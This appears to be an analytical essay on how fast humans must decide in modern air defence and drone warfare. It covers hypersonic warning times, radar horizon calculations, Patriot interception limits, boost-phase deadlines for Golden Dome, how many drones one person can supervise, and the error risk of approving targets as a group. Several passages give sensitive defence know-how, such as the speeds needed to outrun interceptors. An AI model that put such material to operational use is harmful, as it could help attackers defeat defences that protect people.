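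This probably explains why published warning times differ so much. Space Symposium 365's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* cites a 2017 RAND study estimating that leaders could have as little as six minutes to react, about a quarter of the time they would have against an intercontinental missile. Six minutes is roughly the warning a ground radar can provide alone. A government with early-warning satellites learns of an intercontinental launch some 20 minutes earlier, but it doesn't learn which city the glider is heading for. Kaushal thinks most countries can't obtain the satellites needed to track gliders on their own, so a smaller country without a well-equipped ally may have only the six minutes.

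### The Pentagon's reply

In 2021 Michael White, then the Pentagon's principal director for hypersonics, answered an earlier version of this analysis in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step*. He accepted the intercontinental flight times but said they were "not the relevant metric". The United States was building only shorter-range hypersonic weapons with conventional warheads, for strikes it then assigned to subsonic cruise missiles and bombers. A strike that took them two hours or more would take a hypersonic weapon 10 to 20 minutes. In two hours a defender can send up fighters, reload launchers and move radars and command posts, most of which can't be done in ten minutes.

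He also distinguished detecting a missile from tracking it well enough to shoot it down. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, only gravity acts on it, so a computer can predict its path. A glider can turn, and may fly around the area a radar is searching. An article from DIACC, an air-power conference in Dubai, reports that infrared satellites likewise detect a launch early but are not precise enough for an interception.

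Other critics objected that the HTV-2 was a decade old and had never completed a full test flight. Tracy replied that nobody had published evidence that newer gliders were much better. Later evidence slightly supports him. In *Hypersonic Weapons: Vulnerability to Missile Defenses and Comparison to MaRVs*, Wright and Tracy (2023) estimate that the cone-shaped glider the US Army and Navy chose gets only 2.2 units of lift per unit of drag, less than the HTV-2.

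The Pentagon's director was right about tracking, and Tracy and Wright's work on satellites doesn't really contradict him. His comparison of flight times is a less convincing account of what defenders now face, because Wright and Tracy find that a ballistic missile with a warhead that can steer on the way down often does the same job as a glider and arrives at least as fast. They cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that gliders could cost a third more than such missiles.

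China and Russia have had ballistic missiles of regional range for decades, so they could already hit an American base in Japan within minutes. The United States had few comparable weapons, because a treaty with Moscow banned land-based missiles of that range until 2019. The fall in warning time from two hours to ten minutes is therefore a much bigger change for a country facing American hypersonic weapons than for Americans facing Chinese ones.

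### Working out the radar horizon

A radar can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so the radar horizon lies a little beyond the visible one. Engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which gives:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the greatest detection distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres.

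If a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea, a glider at a height of 25 kilometres comes over the horizon about 670 kilometres away. At 1.8 kilometres a second, or about Mach 6, it would arrive about 370 seconds later. A subsonic anti-ship missile skimming 5 metres above the waves appears at about 28 kilometres and, at 0.3 kilometres a second, arrives in 92 seconds. The ship therefore has about four times as long to respond to the glider, even though the glider is six times as fast.

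Both times are upper limits, because a hill may block the view, the radar may be searching elsewhere, or the echo may be too faint to notice at that range. Kaushal adds that the hot, electrically charged gas around a hypersonic vehicle tends to absorb radar waves. Wright and Tracy expect radars to detect gliders at 400 kilometres or more, so 400 kilometres is a safer figure for planning.

The decision window is what remains of each of these times after subtracting an assumed 70 seconds: 30 to confirm the track, 10 to pass the order and 30 for the interceptor's flight. Real figures vary with the equipment and the crew, but using the same total for every case makes the cases easier to compare.

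| Incoming missile | Detection distance | Time to impact | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider at 25 km, seen at the horizon | 670 km | 370 seconds | 300 seconds |
| The same glider, first seen at 400 km | 400 km | 220 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missile, seen at the horizon | 28 km | 92 seconds | 22 seconds |

On these assumptions, the slowest missile gives by far the least warning. Navies have faced such short warning times since the 1970s, so they put automatic guns on ships long before anyone deployed a hypersonic glider.

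The glider is more dangerous if it turns, because the crew may need longer to be sure it is heading for them. If that takes two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the 150-second window shrinks to 60. A satellite that has tracked the glider since launch can restore some of that time by supplying the radar with the glider's position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* quotes Masao Dahlgren, who wrote a CSIS report on such sensors, as saying that "better sensors mean cheaper interceptors."

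Kaushal points out that gliders fly higher than most air defences can reach and lower than most ballistic missile defences are built for. If allied forces classify a glider differently from one another, they can waste critical seconds working out which of them should deal with it. Commanders could settle who is responsible years before an attack, without buying anything or giving a machine more authority.

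### Minutes to decide, seconds to hit

Deciding in time is of little use if no interceptor can reach the weapon. Wright and Tracy reviewed the American systems in a 2023 paper. Those that hit warheads in space can't work below about 100 kilometres, because air friction would heat and blind their infrared sensors. THAAD, a mobile system against regional missiles, has a similar limit at 40 kilometres. A glider flies below both limits, at about 28 kilometres at Mach 5 and 38 kilometres at Mach 10. Patriot can hit a glider only as it dives on its target.

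An interceptor needs two to three times the sideways acceleration of its target to hit it reliably. In the atmosphere, the sideways acceleration a vehicle can achieve grows with the square of its speed, so a slow interceptor is at a severe disadvantage. Using estimates for the latest Patriot interceptor and a typical glider, Wright and Tracy derive a rule of thumb that the interceptor must fly at least as fast as its target. They estimate the Patriot's speed at Mach 6. Since a glider loses speed in its dive, Patriot should be able to intercept most gliders that begin the dive below about Mach 10.

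The attacker can beat it by arriving faster, but drag slows the glider along the way. To start its dive at Mach 10 after gliding 1,000 kilometres, the glider has to begin the glide at about Mach 13, which takes a much heavier rocket.

Hypersonic cruise missiles have an engine to overcome drag, but Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, calculate that the missiles' jet fuel gives too little thrust above Mach 7 or 8. The missiles take longer than gliders to cover the same distance, and Patriot should be able to hit them. But they are lighter than gliders of the same range and can turn more during the approach. Russia's ship-launched Zircon reportedly flies about 400 kilometres at Mach 5 to 6, which takes roughly four minutes. If it cruises at an altitude of 20 kilometres, as an American test vehicle did, it could be above the horizon of a radar near the target for most of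 the flight.

Patriot protects an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius. A glider at Mach 6 crosses the last 40 kilometres in about 22 seconds. Even a crew that has watched it for three minutes has to fit every interception into those 22 seconds, with hardly any chance to fire, see whether the shot hit and fire again. Kaushal expects defenders to launch more interceptors at once instead, which empties their magazines sooner.

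But the officer doesn't have to decide in those 22 seconds. After identifying the glider at 300 kilometres, nearly three minutes before impact, the officer can approve the engagement and let the computer choose when to launch. If the glider turns away, the system doesn't fire. A person has still judged that particular object, which the captain in the strait could not arrange.

Ships are less well placed to intercept hypersonic weapons. According to Wright and Tracy, the Navy's current interceptors for this task fly at about Mach 4, which may be too slow. Military Machine reports that the destroyer USS Pinckney tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target in March 2025 and simulated an engagement, but didn't fire an interceptor.

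### Testing the 90 seconds

Emil Michael argued for looser limits on military AI using a scenario in which the United States had 90 seconds to act against missiles travelling at hypersonic speed. To have that much time, someone must detect the missiles 144 kilometres away if they travel at Mach 5 (1.6 kilometres a second), or about 270 kilometres away at Mach 10.

Those are short distances for a last-stage defence. By the horizon formula, a radar 20 metres above the ground could see a Mach 5 glider about 700 kilometres away. The horizon could hide a missile until it was 144 kilometres away only if the missile flew less than a kilometre above the ground, and gliders don't fly that low until the last part of their dive. The late detection would need another explanation, such as a damaged radar or one pointing the wrong way.

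The 90-second figure seems more plausible if it means the decision window and not the whole time from detection to impact. Adding the 70 seconds of deductions gives 160 seconds, which means the weapon would be detected 256 kilometres away at Mach 5 or 480 kilometres away at Mach 10. If a radar first detected a Mach 10 glider at 400 kilometres, the glider would arrive in 133 seconds at constant speed, leaving a window of only 63 seconds. Ninety seconds is therefore believable for a base that relies on one radar and has had no satellite warning. It does not fit an attack on the American mainland well, because satellites would detect the launch of a long-range glider about 25 minutes before it arrived.

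In one interview, Michael described the missile as Chinese. The Chinese glider that Wright and Tracy describe reportedly has a range of 1,200 kilometres, so it threatens bases in the western Pacific but not the United States itself.

### Ninety seconds from orbit

In his interview with Pirate Wires, Michael also applied the figure to Golden Dome's planned space weapons. An interceptor in orbit would try to destroy a missile during its boost phase, while the rocket is still burning and before it releases a warhead or glider. The deadline is the end of the burn and doesn't depend on the radar horizon or the time of impact.

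Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, chaired the American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defence. In *Golden Dome* (2026), he allows 30 seconds to detect a launch, 15 to compute the missile's initial path and 30 to work out what kind of missile it is and whether it is attacking. The interceptor then needs 45 to 75 seconds to reach the missile.

North Korea's Hwasong-18 missile has to burn for 158 seconds to reach Seattle. Given the interceptor's flight time, the defence must fire no later than 83 to 113 seconds after launch. Michael's 90 seconds falls inside that range, so it is a good rough deadline for an orbital defence. The first three steps take 75 seconds, which leaves 8 to 38 seconds for a decision. To reach Fairbanks, in Alaska, the missile has to burn for only 137 seconds. That leaves 17 seconds at best, and with a slower interceptor the deadline passes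 before the defence has identified the missile.

A computer can decide in far less than 17 seconds, which so far supports Michael, but some missiles burn too briefly for a faster decision to help. Lamb notes that a submarine close enough to the United States could hit a city with a missile that burns for 100 seconds. After the first 75 seconds, an interceptor would have 25 seconds left to reach the missile and would need at least 45. The rockets on the shorter-range hypersonic weapons in Wright and Tracy's 2023 paper burn for about a minute and a half, which would leave the interceptor only 15 seconds. Removing the person would not help in either case, because the interceptor is too far away. Faster detection and classification would help more than a faster decision.

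Michael also argues that AI could tell a warhead from a decoy, but this mostly applies to a later part of the flight. Missiles usually release decoys after the boost phase, although an attacker could also launch decoy rockets. An intercontinental warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for people to take part in the decision, but neither people nor software can reliably pick out the real warhead. A glider poses a different problem because it soon drops back into the atmosphere, where heat would blind the infrared sensors of today's space interceptors.

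Golden Dome would also need many interceptors, because each one orbits the Earth and is out of reach of any given launch site most of the time. Lamb estimates that it would take about 6,000 to have one in position against a single solid-fuelled missile fired from anywhere at the lower 48 states, and about 60,000 against a barrage of ten, which is closer to Michael's scenario.

The programme is a long way from that. In August, DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that its first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) describes the programme's leader appealing for money the same month. By September, senior officers saw a key role for AI in the command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To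 Speed Up Decision-Making*. Lamb agrees that a boost-phase defence would need a great deal of automation, but considers this one of the main reasons not to build it.

### Hypersonic missiles in combat

Many of the missiles that governments have called hypersonic in recent wars are ballistic missiles. The best-known example is Russia's Kinzhal, first fired at Ukraine in March 2022. It reportedly reaches Mach 10, but Wright and Tracy classify it as an air-launched ballistic missile that steers with fins on the way down. Hypersonic weapons are usually defined as manoeuvring within the atmosphere for much of their flight, which Kinzhal doesn't do. Russia's Oreshnik, which hit the city of Dnipro in November 2024, is an intermediate-range ballistic missile, a class that travels at about Mach 10 or faster. Russia's Zircon, a cruise missile with its own engine, does meet the definition. Wright and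 Tracy think Russia may have first used it in early 2024.

The boundary between re-entry vehicles and boost-glide vehicles is partly a matter of degree. Acton told the Carnegie Endowment (2018) that people tend to call a re-entry vehicle a boost-glide vehicle if it can glide for hundreds or thousands of miles. Kaushal thinks the argument over labels distracts from the fact that these missiles all cut warning times and fly where existing defences are weakest. He is surely right for the crew of a Patriot battery. The label matters more when a government cites Kinzhal strikes as proof that gliders have transformed war, because the Kinzhal is not a glider.

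Kinzhals have often given Ukraine more warning than their speed suggests. The aircraft that carries them, the MiG-31K, has to take off and climb before launching, and Ukraine declares a nationwide air alert when one takes off. Kaushal points out that a missile launched from the ground or a ship has no such preparatory stage. But people in Kyiv or Lviv can't tell from the alert whether a missile is coming for them, and often the aircraft lands without firing.

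Ukrainian crews shot down a Kinzhal with a Patriot over Kyiv in May 2023, although Russia had described the missile as unstoppable. In August 2024 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said his forces had intercepted 28 of 111 Kinzhals and two of six Zircons. These low rates don't show that crews had too little time to decide, because Ukraine has few Patriot batteries, each covers a small area, and Russia could aim at places with none. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles, including Kinzhals, fell from 37% in August 2025 to about 6% in September. Officials blamed changes that made the missiles manoeuvre more in their final dive, which would make them harder to hit without making them any faster.

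Defenders have done better in the Middle East, where Lamb reports that Israel and the United States together intercepted about 60% to 80% of the medium-range missiles that Iran fired at Israel. The missiles flew 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres at about 3 kilometres a second, nearly twice the minimum speed for a hypersonic weapon. The flight takes roughly 6 to 11 minutes, long enough for Israel to send alerts to people's phones before the sirens sound.

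Iran and the Houthis, the Yemeni movement it arms, both describe some of their missiles as hypersonic. In September 2024 the Houthis fired what they called a hypersonic missile at central Israel and said it had covered 2,040 kilometres in eleven and a half minutes. That is an average of just under 3 kilometres a second, about the same as Lamb's figure for Iran's medium-range missiles.

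## How many machines one person can supervise

A swarm strains a defender's attention more than their reaction time. Most drones are slow enough that a crew can see them a minute or more before they arrive, but one person can judge only one at a time. Extra staff can therefore help against a swarm, though not against a single fast missile.

### Fifty drones in a minute

Suppose 50 drones will all reach a base within 60 seconds. Ignoring the time the guns need, one person has 1.2 seconds to review each drone. If each decision takes five seconds, the minimum ARI wants for autonomous attacks, one person can review 12 drones, and the other 38 will arrive unreviewed. Reviewing all 50 would take 250 seconds, so the base needs five people, because four have only 240 seconds between them.

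Earlier detection can replace extra staff. One person working alone is 190 seconds short, and a Shahed-type drone covers 9.5 kilometres in that time. A radar that detects the drones 9.5 kilometres further out therefore lets the base manage with four fewer officers. To gain the same 190 seconds against missiles at Mach 5, the radar would have to detect them 300 kilometres further out.

These calculations favor the defenders because they assume the radar shows every drone from the start, no two officers review the same drone, and nobody spends more than five seconds on a difficult case. Quick decisions also do little to help a base that has only 30 interceptors to stop 50 drones.

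### The fan-out formula

An army that sends out a swarm has a similar shortage on its own side, because somebody has to supervise the machines. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can run at once the "fan-out". It depends partly on what Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call neglect time, which is how long a robot can work usefully without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate the number of robots to that time and to the time a person spends on each one:

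machines per person ≈ (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each check takes 10, one operator can supervise seven robots. After checking one, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is just enough time to check the other six.

Olsen and Wood also ran trials in which people sent simulated robots to search an area. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper's online experiments suggested that for some tasks the benefit does not level off.

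The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, in a regular rotation. With seven robots, the operator is busy for all 70 seconds of each cycle, so if one check takes 30 seconds instead of 10, the other six robots each wait an extra 20 seconds. With five robots, the operator has 20 spare seconds in each cycle, so the delay shrinks as the operator works through them. A sensible commander would therefore assign fewer than seven. In combat the rotation may break down completely, because a jammer can make every drone need help at once.

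The calculation also leaves out the seconds an operator needs to remember what each robot was doing. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010), based on work with humanoid soccer robots, adds that the calculation ignores false alarms. If false alarms make each robot call for attention every 30 seconds instead of every 60, the number of robots one person can supervise falls from seven to four.

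For weapons, the formula's most serious omission is the quality of the check. Ten seconds may be enough to confirm that a drone is on course. If the operator also has to judge whether a lorry is carrying ammunition, and that takes a minute, the formula gives a limit of two machines per operator.

One person might be able to supervise many more robots in either of two ways. To supervise 100 robots with ten-second checks, each robot would have to operate alone for 16.5 minutes between checks. Alternatively, the operator could direct groups instead of single robots, so that seven groups of 15 would make 105 robots but only seven things to check.

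### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA tried both approaches in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which aimed to let one person direct up to 250 small ground and air robots across several city blocks. In November 2021, one of the programme's teams took its swarm to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports what happened there and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

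The robots were quadcopters and small wheeled vehicles that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The commander worked in a cinder-block building with no view of them and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, and the commander released it in stages. After that, the commander gave general orders, such as surveying a particular building, and the software usually picked which robots to send. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams compares these orders to the plays a quarterback chooses in American football. The robots planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could request a replacement automatically.

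Two commanders took turns, and the researchers collected data on twelve shifts, most lasting one to three and a half hours. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm combined the readings into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes the experimenter asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from one to seven.

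Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range. But on the day important visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. After the visitors left, the share fell to about 5%.

The longest overload, which lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the mobile network linking the robots kept failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. The size of the swarm had little to do with it. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload scores mostly stayed in the normal range. Supervising 30 vehicles over a failing network may therefore be harder than supervising 100 that respond reliably.

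Both commanders disliked having to pick out individual robots. One said that without automatic allocation they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for anything else. One described feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't tell real robots from simulated ones, because launching a real drone by mistake might have hurt the crew nearby. The commander said "we were flying blind" on another occasion, when the position data ran at least half a minute late.

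### What the commanders did not have to judge

The figure of 100 needs qualifying. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated and robots dropped out throughout the shift. On the last day, the team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area, and two commanders working at the same time deployed 110. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on another team's swarm at the same exercise, raises the question of whether one operator can command more than 150.

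The two commanders split the town into east and west. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder, mostly because of the talking and having to work out who had caused something near the boundary. Five officers sharing 50 incoming drones would have several such boundaries, so at least five people would probably be needed.

The sample was only two people, who had both helped to develop the system since 2017 and practised on it for several hours a week. They also had a crew to change batteries, watch for accidents and pass on messages, and a team member often told them which order to give next. An army couldn't expect the same results from a newly trained soldier working alone.

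The workload scores also have gaps. Supervising a swarm is mainly visual work, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers therefore did not measure visual workload and used an average value from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The noise meter failed for much of the exercise. Stress probably pushed some scores too high, since it raises heart rate even when a person is barely moving. The true share of overload could reasonably be higher or lower than 3%.

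The most important limitation for decisions about force is that the targets were printed tags. A robot's camera read a tag, and the software looked up whether it stood for a civilian, an enemy or a bomb. Unlike real targets, the tags couldn't hide, surrender or look like something else. The commander saw the result as an icon and had no picture to compare it with. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the robots often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors, or a display of the system's confidence levels, could add to the commander's workload.

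The study is good evidence that one well-practised person can move roughly a hundred robots around a town. It didn't test whether that person could approve a hundred attacks, and it measured the commanders' workload rather than the quality of their decisions.

### Newer experiments

Later studies are easier to control but use fewer machines. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteers had to say what colour it was. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the number of drones had changed by two or four since the previous clip. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, volunteers did worse after it rose by eight or more and slightly better after it fell by that much.

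The volunteers' own ratings matched the number of drones less closely. After a small cut in the number, they still tended to rate the work as hard, as if they hadn't quite recovered from the larger swarm. One said that adding many drones "increased my stress and decreased performance".

A saturation attack is an extreme case of such a jump, since the screen may go from empty to fifty drones in a few seconds. But the comparison is loose, because the volunteers weren't trained operators and nothing was at stake. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most monitoring of this kind. An operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with surprises, which the experiment left out.

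*From One to Many* (2024) likewise found that people rated a task as more difficult when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Better displays may help. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting a building, using a headset that showed the scene as a tabletop model. The display helped them keep track of the fleet and of which drones they were flying themselves. Six pilots are too few to set a limit, and mistakes in a building inspection are easier to correct than mistakes in combat.

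*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating demanding technical work, concludes from OFFSET that people should move from piloting machines to authorising what they do. It also cites CODE, an earlier DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without radio contact. The commander couldn't authorise anything without that contact. Even with a working link, someone has to decide whether one authorisation covers a single target or fifty.

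### Approving one target or the whole group

Grouping worked well for the OFFSET commanders because their robots were interchangeable. If an order needed a quadcopter with a forward-facing camera, any such quadcopter would do. Targets are not interchangeable. An officer loses very little by ordering 50 drones to take off together without looking at each one, but a group of 50 targets approved that way could include a school bus among 49 enemy vehicles.

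The saving in time is large. In the example of the base, an officer who approves each shot separately needs 250 seconds, while one who looks at the radar picture and approves the whole formation might need ten. But the chance of a mistake grows with the group. Suppose each object that the software marks as hostile has a 98% chance of being hostile, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 50 are hostile is then

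0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

If an officer approves a group of 50 objects at once, and the software identifies each one correctly 98% of the time, the group contains one mistake on average. For the officer to be 95% sure that it contains none, the software would have to be right about each object 99.9% of the time. Errors also often aren't independent. Software that mistakes one kind of civilian vehicle for a military one may make the same mistake about every vehicle of that kind in the area, and a single approval then covers all of them.

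An officer who approves a strike on a whole column also gives up the chance to treat its vehicles differently. Two lorries may both be military targets, but if one is on an empty road and the other is beside a clinic, the officer can't choose to hit only the first. If a court later asks why the army struck a particular vehicle, the officer can only answer that it was in the column.

In the law of war, Article 51 of Additional Protocol I addresses a related danger by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as one. The drafters had area bombing in mind. A swarm in which each drone hits its own target isn't necessarily area bombing, but an officer who approves a cluster of targets in a town without looking at each separately is treating them much as if they were one.

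A sensible compromise would be for software to sort the 50 objects and pick out those that don't fit, for instance because they fly higher or carry a transponder. If 45 look alike and five don't, the officer could spend ten seconds on the large group and ten on each of the others, for a total of 60 seconds. Each doubtful case would then get more time than if five officers divided the whole list among themselves. But the officer looks closely only at what the software flags, so an airliner that the software has placed among the 45 gets no individual check.

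Approving targets as a group is easiest to justify when a tight formation is approaching a base with closed airspace, and hardest in a town, where the objects in a group may have little in common except that the same software selected them.

### Demonstrations in 2026

The systems that companies call swarms in 2026 often leave more of the choice to people than the name suggests. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration by Auterion, a drone software company, on a farm in Maryland. Five quadcopters took off and formed a V. Using the lead drone's video, the operator marked five points on an old British tank and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk-filled bombs. They would have followed the tank if it had moved.

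The operator chose the target and the places to hit, so the drones decided only how to get there. They had much less choice than the Swedish drone that picked out an engineering vehicle by itself. One button press released five weapons, but all five went to a tank the operator had looked at, so approving them together involved no less judgment than approving each one separately. If the five points had been on five different vehicles, the operator would have needed to judge each vehicle.

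Auterion had already tested a swarm with live explosives in Florida early in the year, when its drones destroyed three inflatable tanks. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for which 27 companies have qualified. A Pentagon official called the people in these trials "on the loop" and said a drone can find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. If the drone has to wait for that confirmation, most writers would call the person "in the loop".

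Human confirmation caught an error in a June trial in which the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, and the commanders rejected the targets. The official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they learned to recognise white Toyota pickups in a desert. An officer who approved the whole list at once would have missed the error. Software that enforced the boundary would also have excluded the pickups, without requiring anyone's attention.

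Shield AI, another American company, has tested a mixed group of drones in Oklahoma. According to InternetUA, citing Defence Blog, one of its V-BAT drones flew high as a radio relay for faster Hornet attack drones from a different manufacturer. People loaded a general mission plan before take-off. In flight, Shield AI's Hivemind software changed the drones' routes and reassigned targets among them without human input.

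Reassigning targets is a smaller step if people chose the targets beforehand, because a drone that takes over a damaged neighbour's target leaves the list of things to attack unchanged. The switch can still change the danger to civilians, since a drone with a larger warhead or a different approach route may do more harm at the same spot. The developers predict that having one operator for each drone will disappear for good, but a test with no enemy and no civilians is weak evidence for that.

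China's best-known swarm flights are demonstrations too. In 2017 the state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together. The flight was good evidence that the aircraft could coordinate, but it did not show who would choose their targets in a war.

### Combat in Ukraine

Combat use has been more limited so far. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones using its technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but InternetUA notes that they worked singly, not as a swarm. Meier said drones with a newer version had made hundreds of strikes in which AI helped identify the target. A spokesperson for Ukraine's armed forces said they could not comment.

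Meier says a commander always checks a target that the AI has found before letting the drone strike, although the technology could already work without the check. He says whether to keep the check is "a political decision" and wants his company to stay out of the argument. One person can properly check the target of a single drone before it attacks.

Drones that divide work among themselves are also in use in Ukraine. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a Ukrainian command centre where software works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, given its position, payload and chances of survival. The operator studies what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

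Fink and Westlake help develop such systems, so they have an interest in presenting them as useful and well controlled. They report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many of them under jamming. That is far more experience than any test range can offer. But a mission may have involved one drone or ten, and the total does not show how long an operator looked at a target before confirming it.

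## Whether rapid production and cloud networks shorten decisions

An army that flies 100,000 drone missions loses many drones and must replace them. Zweibelson and others count the speed of replacement among the reasons humans have less time to decide, though factories, printers and networks can shorten decisions only indirectly. An attacker with a steady supply of drones may never have to pause. Designers may change a weapon faster than officials can test it. A headquarters with shared data may take on more targets than its staff can properly check.

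### Drones by the million

Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year, and that China could probably make more than double that. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. These numbers are rough, Driscoll was arguing for more drones, and the Chinese figure is an estimate of capacity rather than of how many drones the army receives. Still, the gap is large, since by his figures Russia was making about 80 times as many drones as the US Army was buying.

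Four million drones a year is one every eight seconds. Most are small attack drones that fly once, so they are more like ammunition than aircraft, and a unit replaces one by taking another from its stock. In 2023 RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. By Driscoll's figure, Ukraine was making more than 300,000 a month two years later.

Supply on that scale gives soldiers near the front fewer quiet days between attacks, but a soldier who notices a drone 500 metres away still has about 18 seconds to react, as when drones were scarce. A tired lookout probably notices drones later and judges them less well. Nobody seems to have measured that effect in combat, and an army with enough people can reduce it by rotating its lookouts.

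Raids on cities work differently because the attacker has to choose between frequent raids, which keep the defenders awake, and large ones, which can overwhelm them. On one night in September 2025, Russia sent more than 800 drones and decoys, according to the Ukrainian air force. That is nearly five days' supply at the following month's average of about 170 a day. Higher output eases the choice, but a raid big enough to saturate a defence will usually come after a lull.

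Defenders' weapons are much slower to replace. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, fewer than two a day, and agreed in January 2026 to work up to 2,000 a year. Slow production makes decisions harder, because an officer with a dozen interceptors left has to judge whether each incoming missile is worth one.

### Printing parts near the front

3D printing probably accounts for a small share of drone output, but neither Ukraine nor the Pentagon appears to publish a count. Workshops mostly print frames, mounts and spare parts, while the motors, batteries, cameras and radios come from factories, many of them Chinese. An army with 4,000 motors can build at most 1,000 four-rotor drones, however many frames it prints.

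A printer can be very useful for repairs. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine an industrial printer the size of a lorry to make spare parts for donated equipment. If a gun is repaired by tomorrow instead of next month, the commander can include it in next week's plan, but whoever decides when to fire it has no less time to make that decision.

3D printing has more effect on design. A unit that finds a weakness in its drones can fly an altered frame two days later. In a July 2025 memo, Hegseth let colonels and navy captains buy and test small drones, including printed prototypes, on their own authority. He also told the services to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, instead of accounting for each one as they would for an aircraft.

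### A machine the commander can afford to lose

Treating drones as consumables can also give people more time to decide. Soldiers often fire early because they could die if they wait and the threat is real. A commander risking only a cheap drone can let the other side shoot first.

The formula for choosing a confidence level shows how much difference this might make. Suppose a patrol in a vehicle sees a lorry approaching, and the patrol's commander considers killing an innocent driver exactly as bad as losing the patrol. The commander should then fire only if the lorry is at least 50% likely to be hostile. If the patrol sends a drone ahead and stays out of range, a missed threat can destroy only the drone. If the commander considers that loss a nineteenth as bad as the driver's death, the threshold rises to 95%. Reaching that level of confidence takes longer, but the patrol can wait because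 only the drone is at risk.

Having more drones also helps, because they can watch a place for longer. One small drone may have enough battery to watch a lorry beside a farmhouse for 20 minutes. Three drones taking turns can watch it for an hour, and in that time somebody will probably open the back, which could show what the lorry is carrying.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone cost more than $100 million, so the lack of a crew mattered more to his decision than the price.

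The argument for patience has limits. Cheap drones don't help a crew defending a base if the base itself is the target. Being able to wait also does no good unless the rules of engagement tell people to do so. And cheap weapons make it worth attacking targets that nobody would have used a missile on. Both armies in Ukraine, for example, now send drones after single soldiers. Rapid production can therefore give a commander more time for each decision to kill but also greatly increase the number of those decisions. It is unclear which effect is larger in practice, because the case for patience rests mostly on reasoning and a few examples.

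### Approving an old version

Both sides in Ukraine keep changing their drones because their opponents keep learning to jam them. Reviewers find it hard to keep up with weapons that change so often.

Suppose a design changes every 30 days and its review takes 90. Reviewers receive version 1 on day 0. Version 2 appears on day 30, version 3 on day 60 and version 4 on day 90, the day they approve version 1. Each approval therefore concerns a design three revisions old:

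revisions behind = review time ÷ time between revisions

Reviewers who can handle only one version at a time will skip versions 2 and 3 and review version 4 next. With three times the staff, they could review every version, but each approval would still arrive three revisions late. Meanwhile, the army can fly either version 1, which the enemy may already know how to jam, or version 4, which nobody has approved.

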